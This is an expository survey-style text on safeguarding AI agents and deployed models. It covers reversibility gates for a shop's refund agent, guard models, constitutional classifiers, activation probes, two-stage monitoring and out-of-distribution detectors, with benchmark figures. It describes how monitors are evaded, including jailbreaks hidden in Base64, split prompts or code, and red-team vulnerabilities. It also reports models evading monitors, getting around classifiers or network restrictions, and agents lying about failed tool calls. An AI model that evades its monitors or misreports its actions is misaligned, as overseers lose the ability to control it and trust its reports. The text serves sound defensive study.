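| Cancel an order | Owner, whether it has shipped | Hold the parcel | Yes, if the item is still in stock |
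| Change an address | Owner, confirmation | Keep the old address and hold the parcel | Yes, until the parcel ships |
| Send a reply | Amounts, dates, recipient | Send a fixed acknowledgement | No, but it can send a correction |

Refusing a refund usually does the shop little harm, because it can pay later, but refusing to cancel an order can cause the harm that the gate should prevent. Suppose a thief has used a customer's account to order a laptop, which is due to leave the warehouse at 17:00. The customer writes from a new address to cancel the order. The gate cannot confirm who is writing, but if it blocks the cancellation, the laptop ships.

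The gate could refer the case to a clerk, but then the waiting time plays the same role as the car's stopping distance. If the queue takes two hours, the gate has to refer the case by 15:00. It also has to allow for a longer queue during a sale or when many strange requests arrive at once. Holding the parcel automatically is a better fallback. It works within seconds, it is safe whether or not the request is genuine, and the shop can reverse it, though the delivery will be late.

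The same choice arises in industrial plants. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI advice to plant operators and counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority. In one distillation column case, the system has to escalate instead of adjusting the equipment itself. *ADMITBench* borrows the separation between adviser and checker from simplex, but states that its framework does not inherit simplex's formal guarantee.

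Asking a person to approve everything soon becomes impractical. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied a gate to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. It would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, a shop whose agent handled 1,000 emails a day, with one run per email, would need about 1,600 approvals a day. The gate considers whether an action can be undone, but it would have asked slightly more often than a simple rule requiring approval for every change.

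### When an action cannot be undone

If the shop could undo any mistake, it could let the agent act first and check later. Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for undoing an action exactly:

1. Someone has recorded the complete earlier state.
2. The agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A refund fails the second requirement once the money reaches the customer's bank, and an email fails the third as soon as it arrives. Even a private file can be hard to restore. In one experiment, restoring the saved version also erased a colleague's later edits.

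Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels classify 115 of 536 common agent tools as irreversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with AI assistance, keeping 75 ratings the same and changing 67 to show that the tool's effects were harder to undo. The review was not independent, but it suggests that people may overestimate how much an agent can undo.

Most agent systems cannot undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some way of rolling back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and methods for undoing effects outside the agent were even rarer. An agent can always delete a mistake from its own working text, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, but this does not recover money it has already spent.

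When an action can't be undone exactly, the shop may be able to compensate, for example by sending a correction or, with permission, charging the customer again. *POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of recovery steps before an action runs, so that a person can inspect the steps before approving. This resembles the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex, except that each recovery step may depend on people and companies the shop does not control. Recovery steps cannot get money back from a thief who has already withdrawn it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes completed payments as irreversible and warns against interfaces that make users think they can undo something when they can't. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore puts the decisive check before a refund or cancellation.

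The shop can also make more of its actions reversible. If it holds approved refunds until the end of the day, a clerk has several hours to cancel any of them at no cost. This delay gives the fallback time to work.

Replies are harder to control because a gate on tool calls can check only part of what they contain. In the LeanGuard tests, attacks that did harm through the text itself still succeeded in 30 percent of customer-service and travel conversations, compared with 41 percent without the gate. The shop could use fixed wording for certain statements. For example, only the payment software could insert "your refund has been issued", and only after paying. The gate would also have to stop the agent from saying the same thing in its own words, and no exact rule can recognise every phrasing. That check needs a learned classifier, which brings back the problem of repeated attempts.

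## Monitoring a deployed model with classifiers and probes

Frontier developers face the shop's problem with misleading replies on a much larger scale. They want to stop their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, but no exact rule can recognise every request for such help or every answer that gives it. They therefore train classifiers to recognise these requests and answers, and run the classifiers on live conversations.

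### Guard models

Developers can add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, to check requests to the main model, its replies, or both. The simplest kind is a general-purpose language model with written instructions about what to flag. It needs no training, but it has to process every conversation again. If it is as capable as the model it guards, it can double the cost of running the service.

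*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested such guard models on requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 91 percent of short attack requests and only 0.3 percent of ordinary coding requests. It also flagged 14 percent of harmless security questions, such as how a past breach had happened. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 7 percent of the harmless security questions, but it also flagged fewer of the short attack requests, 84 percent. These guard models answer only yes or no, so a developer can't adjust a threshold to trade one kind of error for the other.

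### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains its guard models from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that describe allowed and prohibited content. Language models use the rules to generate examples of both, and Anthropic fine-tunes a smaller model as the guard model to tell them apart. To change what the guard model blocks, Anthropic rewrites the rules, generates new examples and retrains it.

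The first published version, from 2025, had one classifier for requests and another for replies. The second checked each reply as the model wrote it, so it could stop a reply partway through. Together they increased computation by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

A reply can look harmless on its own but harmful when read with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced separate classifiers for requests and replies with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. They paid testers to try to extract answers to eight prohibited questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and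 two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier needed about 50 percent more compute because it used a larger model to check replies.

Tests like these show how hard it is to find a weakness, but they do not measure recall on harmful conversations in real use. High recall on one kind of attack does not establish recall in real use either. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks one known technique in over 99 percent of cases, but that figure is little evidence of how well it blocks techniques that nobody has reported.

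### Probes on activations

A guard model has to process text that the main model has already processed. A probe avoids this by reading the main model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score after each token:

zₜ = w · xₜ + b

Here xₜ is the list of activations at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

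Training is harder than the formula suggests, because each label applies to a whole conversation while the probe scores each token. Two users may start with the same chemistry question, and only one may go on to ask about a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards "50 percent harmful", although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful. The harmless opening then has almost no effect on training, while a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation is heavily penalized. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm.

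The probe's threshold was set so that the probe refused 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, roughly 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to classify requests from activations at a layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found that how a probe combines its token scores matters a great deal for long inputs. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens of a 900,000-token input, and the probe gives each of them a score of 5 and every other token a score of −1. The average over the whole input is −0.9999, which looks harmless, but the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 5. Their preferred probe uses a ten-token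 window and weights some tokens in it more than others.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard model | Probe averaging all tokens | Probe using the highest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Recall, short attack requests | 91.4% | 86.3% | 91.4% |
| Recall, attacks in very long inputs | 93.9% | 0.9% | 97.0% |
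| Recall, attacks built up over several messages | 86.5% | 36.7% | 73.8% |

The window probe performs about as well as the guard model overall and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It was trained only on short inputs. Training another probe on long inputs cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The results informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini products.

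### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer monitors 10 million conversations, and one in 100,000 is harmful. The monitor has 99 percent recall and a 0.1 percent false positive rate.

- Of the 100 harmful conversations, it catches 99.
- Of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, it flags about 10,000.

Only about 1 percent of the alarms are real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each one, checking them all takes about 840 hours. The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is:

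precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. Perfect recall would add only one real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate that low takes about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

The shop has an easier problem. If one in 1,000 of its agent's replies is misleading, the same monitor would raise about as many real alarms as false ones.

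The false alarm rate also depends on whether the developer counts exchanges or whole conversations. If a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent per exchange and its errors are independent, it will raise an alarm in about 2 percent of harmless conversations with 20 exchanges. Long agent runs make this worse. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should check what an alarm refers to before they treat a good probe score as a good alarm. It cites a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 that did not necessarily identify malicious content. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so it does not depend on how rare positive examples are in use.

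### Adding a cheap first stage

Developers can use less compute and raise fewer false alarms by running a lightweight monitor on every conversation and a more compute-intensive one only on those the first flags. Suppose the first stage flags 99 of the 100 harmful conversations and 5 percent of the harmless ones, which is about 500,000. The second stage is the monitor from the previous example. If the two stages make unrelated errors, the second catches 98 harmful conversations and raises 500 false alarms, so about one alarm in six is real.

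But both stages may flag the same harmless conversations, such as a student's questions about viruses. If the first stage flags everything that the second would wrongly flag, the system will still raise 10,000 false alarms, and the developer will have saved only computing power. A real system will fall between these extremes. The second stage also can't catch a harmful conversation that the first one missed, so developers set the first threshold low.

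The average compute per conversation is c₁ + e × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute used by the two stages and e is the share of conversations that the first stage escalates. In Anthropic's first system of this kind, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. Taking c₂ as 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77 percent of it. Replacing the first stage with a probe makes c₁ almost zero. Cunningham and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic. For escalated conversations, the final decision combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

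| Anthropic system | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. At that rate, the system would make 5,000 refusals in 10 million conversations. At most 100 of them could be justified at the harm rate in the example.

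The final system clearly uses less compute than the older design, but the evidence on its robustness is weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries against it. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that queries are independent, but they are not, because testers build on what they learn.

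Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe clears requests below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one and sends the rest to a guard model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the guard model and handled about 8 percent of requests, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the guard model alone, though the margins of error overlap.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. A "safety reasoner", a language model trained to apply OpenAI's policy, then decides whether to block the reply. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system had a recall of 94.8 percent for biology and 80.6 percent for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives no matching false positive rates, so readers cannot tell from these figures how many alarms would be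 real.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measures both kinds of error with a test called BioTIER. The test contains benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign requests allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 percent. These results combine the monitors with the model's own refusals, so they do not show how much the monitors contributed.

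### What happens after an alarm

A developer can tolerate more false alarms if each one does little harm. When a classifier for Claude Fable 5 raises an alarm, the system sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch so that it could release the model sooner for other uses. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

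That margin varies by subject and model. Anthropic chose a wider one in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. Its safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has the strong safeguards, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for access to Mythos.

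Users still get worse answers when there is a false alarm. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to the fallback model, then Claude Opus 4.8. The combined score of 22.0 percent implies that the safeguards diverted about 15 percent of the tasks. Some of the difference in pass rates may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

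In GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI uses probes to detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. If a probe finds any, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check evaluates the content, then blocks or resumes the reply. A false alarm from the probe therefore only delays the reply briefly, provided the second check gets it right. Repeated alarms can lead OpenAI to review an account and restrict or ban it, which helps with harmful projects that no single conversation would reveal.

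### How these monitors differ from simplex

These systems are laid out like a simplex architecture, with an untrusted model, a decision module and sometimes a fallback, but even the fallback is trusted on different evidence. The original simplex architecture requires a proof that the fallback keeps the system safe, whereas Anthropic trusts Opus 5 with diverted biology requests because it judges that the model knows too little to help much with a weapon.

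A simplex decision module also predicts whether the fallback can still take over in time. Content monitors judge whether text is harmful, but they do not predict what a reader or a tool will do next. This can be enough for a chat reply, because the system can withhold the rest of it, but it is riskier for an agent. OpenAI runs a second kind of monitor on Astra that reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The monitor looks for steps the user did not authorise, such as deleting data, and can pause or end the conversation. But the agent does not wait for the monitor, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can raise an alarm but cannot pause anything. The shop could not rely on such a monitor to stop a refund that the payment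 software completes within a second.

The monitors are also learned, and the evidence that they work comes from tests, not proofs. Determined attackers can still get past them. The UK AI Security Institute found general ways around GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing. The evidence also doesn't automatically carry over to a new model. OpenAI trains its probes separately for each model because activation patterns differ, while the gate on the shop's total refunds needs no such retraining. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* lists monitors becoming outdated after an update as a separate problem.

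A monitor may fail on the same requests as the model it monitors. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1 percent of harmful requests and its monitor misses 5 percent. If the errors are independent, both fail on 0.05 percent of harmful requests. If the monitor misses every request that the model wrongly answers, both fail on 1 percent, and the monitor prevents none of the harmful answers. We might expect some overlap because a probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, and guard models often come from the same family as the model they monitor.

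Developers try to reduce this overlap. OpenAI trains its models' refusals of biology requests separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. They chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which may have inflated the results, although equal weights did nearly as well. The comparison was between monitors, so it does not show how often a monitor misses the requests that the main model wrongly answers.

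A capable model might also evade its monitor on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute found that monitors for GPT-5.6 Sol were much less reliable with access only to its actions than with access to its reasoning as well. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Astra broke fewer safety and security rules than Sol in OpenAI's other tests, so this is evidence more that Astra can evade monitors than that it tends to. In ordinary internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic caught the model trying to get around classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. That figure excludes any attempts the monitoring missed. Anthropic attributes the attempts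 it caught to the model trying to finish the user's task.

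## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A guard model or probe learns from examples of harm, so its errors are hardest to predict on kinds of harm missing from those examples. An OOD detector doesn't need examples of harm, because it learns only what familiar inputs look like. Researchers developed the main OOD detection methods for image classifiers, but most also work on text once a model has converted it into numbers.

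### Scores developed for image classifiers

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. The network computes a score z for each of K labels, softmax turns the scores into probabilities p, and the detector subtracts the largest probability from 1:

OOD score = 1 − max pᵢ

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes maximum softmax probability as a common baseline. The OOD score is one minus the classifier's largest probability. If a classifier with three labels gives a photograph raw scores of 5, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 98 percent and the OOD score is 0.02. Raw scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 give a largest probability of 51 percent and an OOD score of 0.49.

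However, a network can be confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. One reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 0, −4 and −5 also give 98 percent, even though the network found little evidence for any label. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

It is −5.02 for the scores 5, 1 and 0, and −0.02 for 0, −4 and −5. Higher energy means a less familiar input.

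The Mahalanobis distance uses activations from inside the network instead of its final scores. An engineer runs the reference images through the network and records the activations f(x) in a late layer. From these the engineer computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and how they vary together. The distance of a new image is:

d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

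Suppose there are only two activations. Both have a mean of 0, their variances are 4 and 1, and they vary independently. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, but their Mahalanobis distances differ:

- For (4, 0), d = √(4²/4) = 2.
- For (0, 4), d = √(4²/1) = 4.

If the familiar points follow a normal distribution, about 14 percent of them lie at a distance of 2 or more, and about 0.03 percent lie at 4 or more. The distance also depends on how the activations are correlated. If the two activations usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, the point (2, 1) has a distance of 1.03 and (2, −1) has a distance of 4.47. The second distance is larger because that combination of values is rare, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

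A detector can also estimate how probable an input is. A language model does this for text, usually expressed as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here pₜ is the probability the model assigns to token t given the earlier tokens. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.

An input can have a high probability without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin. Similarly, with 1,024 independent, normally distributed activations of variance 1, the density is highest at the mean, but 90 percent of points lie in a shell between 30.8 and 33.2 units from it. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) found such a shell in 10,000 embeddings of safe text.

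Short, common phrases are probable under any language model. To account for this, the detector computes a likelihood ratio, which is an email's probability under a model trained on the reference set divided by its probability under a general model. A low ratio suggests that the email does not belong to the reference set.

### Thresholds and test measures

To set a threshold, an engineer scores familiar examples and picks a percentile of the scores. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the training scores. At the 99th, 1 percent of the training prompts raise an alarm, but the paper's precision and recall imply that about 3.5 percent of new prompts of the same kind did. The detector had been fitted to the training prompts, so it scored them as more typical than new ones. Held-out examples give a more accurate threshold, but a strict threshold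 requires many of them. With 2,000 examples, the 99th percentile depends on the 20 highest scores.

Researchers mainly compare detectors by AUC, which needs no threshold, by the false positive rate at a fixed recall, usually 95 percent, or by the recall at a fixed false positive rate. The last is closest to what a developer needs, and a detector can look much worse by that measure than by AUC. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.937 on Llama 3 8B. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of safe inputs, it caught only 46 percent of unsafe ones.

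### Familiar compared with what?

An image classifier for road signs has a training set that an engineer can describe, and a photograph of a cow is clearly outside it. A frontier model's training data cover most subjects that people write about. Shaheen and Mendelson note that this blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Developers therefore have to choose a narrower reference set, and the choice determines what an alarm means:

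| Reference set | What an alarm suggests |
|---|---|
| The guard model's training data | The guard model may be wrong about this input |
| Prompts known to be safe | Someone should check this input for harm |
| The requests an agent is meant to handle | The request belongs elsewhere |
| The emails used to measure a failure rate | The measured rate may not apply |

None of these alarms shows that an input is harmful. A customer who reports a broken kettle in Welsh is unusual but harmless. A customer who lies about a missing parcel may write the same email as an honest customer. The agent's false promise of a refund can also read just like a true one.

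### Learning only what is safe

Ganguly and colleagues nevertheless treat safety as an OOD problem. They argue that attackers keep inventing new kinds of prompt, so it is easier to describe safe use than to list every harm. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones:

1. Three embedding models each turn the prompt into a list of numbers.
2. For each list, T3 compares the new prompt with the safe ones. A prompt's neighbourhood is the region that reaches as far as its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. T3 checks whether the new prompt lies in any safe prompt's neighbourhood, and in how many. It also checks whether any safe prompts lie in the new prompt's neighbourhood, and how many.
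3. This gives four numbers per embedding model, or twelve in total. T3 fits a statistical model to the values that safe prompts produce.
4. It flags a new prompt if its twelve numbers are improbable under that model.

If new prompts resemble the safe ones, each safe prompt has a k/n chance of lying in a given new prompt's neighbourhood, where n is the number of new prompts. For k = 5 and n = 1,000, that chance is 0.5 percent, so the neighbourhood would contain about 200 of 40,000 safe prompts. If the new prompt instead belongs to a tight group of similar attacks, its neighbourhood is small and may contain no safe prompts.

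Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 18 benchmarks. The table compares the AUC of one version with that of a strong competitor on six of them:

| Benchmark | T3 | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 0.921 (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 0.971 (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.958 | 0.891 (OpenAI's moderation service) |
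| OR-Bench (toxic prompts and safe ones that sound risky) | 0.934 | 0.931 (DuoGuard) |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 0.889 (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails (requests for harmful content) | 0.608 | 0.853 (DuoGuard) |

T3 did best on offensive posts, which look nothing like instructions to a chatbot. On BeaverTails it performed only slightly better than chance, while a classifier trained on examples of harm did much better.

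The paper's main claim is that T3 reduces false positives by a factor of up to 40 compared with specialised safety models. It measures false positives as the share of safe prompts flagged at a threshold that catches 95 percent of harmful ones. On OffensEval, that share was 2.0 percent for T3, 51.7 percent for the Perspective API (Google's moderation service) and 75.2 percent for the guard model DuoGuard. On Civil Comments, the Perspective API did better than T3, with 14.1 percent against 17.2 percent.

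The published numbers also suggest that the reported rates are the share of harmful inputs missed, rather than the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged. In one test with 46 jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate is 4.35 percent. That matches 2 of the 46 jailbreaks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. T3 therefore appears to have missed 2.0 percent of the offensive posts at a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of safe prompts.

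Half of T3's measurements also depend on which other prompts are in the test. If the harmful prompts all come from one collection, they are likely to be each other's nearest neighbours, which makes them easy to recognise as a group. A lone attack among thousands of ordinary prompts has no such neighbours. When Ganguly and colleagues left out the measurements that use the new prompts' neighbourhoods, the reported error rate rose from 1–2 percent to 20–35 percent.

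T3 is fast enough to check a reply while a model is generating it. Checking about every 20 tokens added 1.5 percent to the time needed for 500 prompts and 6 percent for 5,000. The model generating the replies had only 125 million parameters, far fewer than T3's embedding models. A frontier model takes much longer to produce each token, so the checks should add a smaller percentage to the total time, but it may also leave less idle GPU time for T3.

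### Failures held out of training

It is hard to test whether a monitor can catch new kinds of failure, because commercial guard models have already been trained on many known ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models on deliberately limited data. Their benchmark, MOOD, provides about 85,000 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe, which exclude seven kinds of failure that appear only in the tests.

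Four of the seven test sets have prompts unlike those in training. These sets contain jailbreaks, insecure code, agents that lie about failed or missing tools, and agents that secretly use tools for something the user did not ask for. The other three have familiar prompts but unusual replies, in which the assistant flatters the user excessively, tries to control the user, or schemes, which here means planning harm in its visible reasoning while trying to avoid detection.

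Feng and colleagues combined the guard model's score with an OOD score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ × S_OOD(x)

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They set the threshold so that 1 percent of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. The table shows recall with Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model:

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
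|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

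The paper reports that adding OOD detectors raised average recall from 39 to 45 percent, but that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar failures alone, recall rose from 31 to 39 percent with both detectors.

With both detectors, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters also matched one with 32 billion parameters and no detectors. Their average recall was 36.7 and 36.0 percent, or 29.9 and 28.5 percent when the familiar conversations are excluded. Adding both detectors did little for Gemma 2 27B, raising its recall only from 40.4 to 40.8 percent, although Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 43.0 percent. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

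These monitors missed nearly all the failures involving tools and code, which the average doesn't show. In one conversation, a user asks for a playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says it has created the playlist. Almost every token is ordinary, so averaging over the whole conversation hides the few that matter. The refund agent's shop would care most about this kind of failure, since an agent that reports a refund it never paid would look just as ordinary.

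The benefit also depends on how many false alarms a developer can accept. When Feng and colleagues allowed false alarms on 2 percent of safe conversations, Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1 to 56.3 percent. At 0.5 percent, it raised recall only from 33.7 to 34.9 percent. Anthropic's deployed monitors refuse 0.1 percent of traffic or less, so these results give little reason to expect a large gain at such strict thresholds.

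More varied training data may help more than OOD detection. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven failures and tested each on the one left out. Recall on the left-out failure averaged 52 percent, compared with 39 percent for the original guard model with both detectors. Recall on hidden tool use rose from 2.8 to 40.7 percent. But some of the failures resemble each other, especially the two involving tools, which biases the comparison towards the extra training. Recall on insecure code, which isn't similar to any of the other failures, reached only 1.9 percent. OOD detection was no better there, so neither approach solves the problem of new kinds of failure.

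### The cost of unfamiliar but harmless conversations

MOOD includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 98.4 percent when combined with Mahalanobis distance and 10.9 percent when combined with perplexity. Perplexity provided more than half of the gain in average recall with far fewer of these false alarms. If this result holds for languages other than Swahili, perplexity is the safer first choice for a service whose users write in many languages.

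Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data for the Mahalanobis distance. The false positive rate fell to 7.6 percent, and average recall on the unsafe conversations did not change. A developer can therefore correct this kind of error with a few examples, but only after someone has noticed it and checked that the conversations are harmless. The added conversations might also make harmful Swahili conversations harder to detect, which the experiment did not test.

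This result raises a question about T3's performance across languages. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3's AUC hardly varied across 14 languages on one benchmark, even though it had learned only from English text. They interpret this as evidence that harmful text has a similar signature in every language. But they compared the harmful prompts with their general collection of safe prompts, not with safe prompts in the same languages, so T3 may have recognised some of the harmful prompts only because they were not in English.

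### Are harmful prompts unusual by definition?

Ganguly and colleagues write that adversarial prompts are "by definition" out of distribution, because they must deviate from natural language to work. This is plausible for some jailbreaks. For example, a request encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, looks nothing like what a normal user types. In MOOD, OOD detectors raised recall more on jailbreaks than on any other failure, which supports the claim for jailbreaks in general.

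The claim is wrong for harm in general. Three of MOOD's failures occur in response to familiar prompts, so a detector that checks only the prompt would find nothing unusual. Ganguly and colleagues' own results also include counterexamples. When they applied plain Mahalanobis distance to prompt embeddings, its AUC was 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests. An AUC of 0.22 means that a harmful prompt looked more typical than a safe one 78 percent of the time. One possible reason is that the safe prompts covered everything from recipes to programming, while harmful "how do I" questions lay near the middle of that range.

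T3's near-perfect scores and MOOD's low recall may both be accurate, because the two tests differ in several ways:

- **Where the text comes from.** T3's harmful and safe prompts mostly come from different collections, so a detector can succeed by telling a social media post from an instruction. OR-Bench is an exception, with safe and toxic prompts from the same source. T3 still did well there, but its lead over DuoGuard almost disappeared.
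- **What counts as familiar.** T3 mainly learned from ordinary, helpful instructions. MOOD's reference conversations start with prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection that contains many hostile questions, so an angry or violent prompt is not unusual. When Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred replies in HH-RLHF as their safe set and the rejected ones as the harmful set, T3 and every other method did about as well as chance.
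- **What the failure is.** Most of T3's benchmarks contain requests or posts that are offensive or harmful in themselves. MOOD also contains polite conversations in which the assistant lies.
- **Where the threshold is.** MOOD allows false alarms on 1 percent of familiar safe conversations, while T3's figures apparently allow 5 percent.

Ganguly and colleagues blame the HH-RLHF result on safe examples that already contained toxic text, and conclude that the reference set needs careful selection. They point out that T3 caught nearly all of the 46 jailbreaks disguised as study questions when it was trained on a clean set. A shop could select its reference emails just as carefully, but some of its real customers will still write angry emails. These will trigger alarms if the shop removes angry emails from the reference set, but keeping them in will make threats look more familiar.

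Neither paper runs its detector on the other's test sets. Testing T3 on MOOD, with MOOD's reference data and threshold, would show how much of the gap comes from the detector and how much from the tests.

### Learning from alarms

Developers can also use an alarm to identify which examples a guard model needs. Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard for a toll-road company whose customer service assistant runs on a language model. Their first results suggested that a fixed guard model might not be enough. Llama Guard 8B blocked 72 percent of 100 unsafe prompts in plain English, but 50 percent when the same prompts were split into pieces for the model to reassemble, 20 percent when they were hidden in computer code, and 12 percent when they were encoded in Base64.

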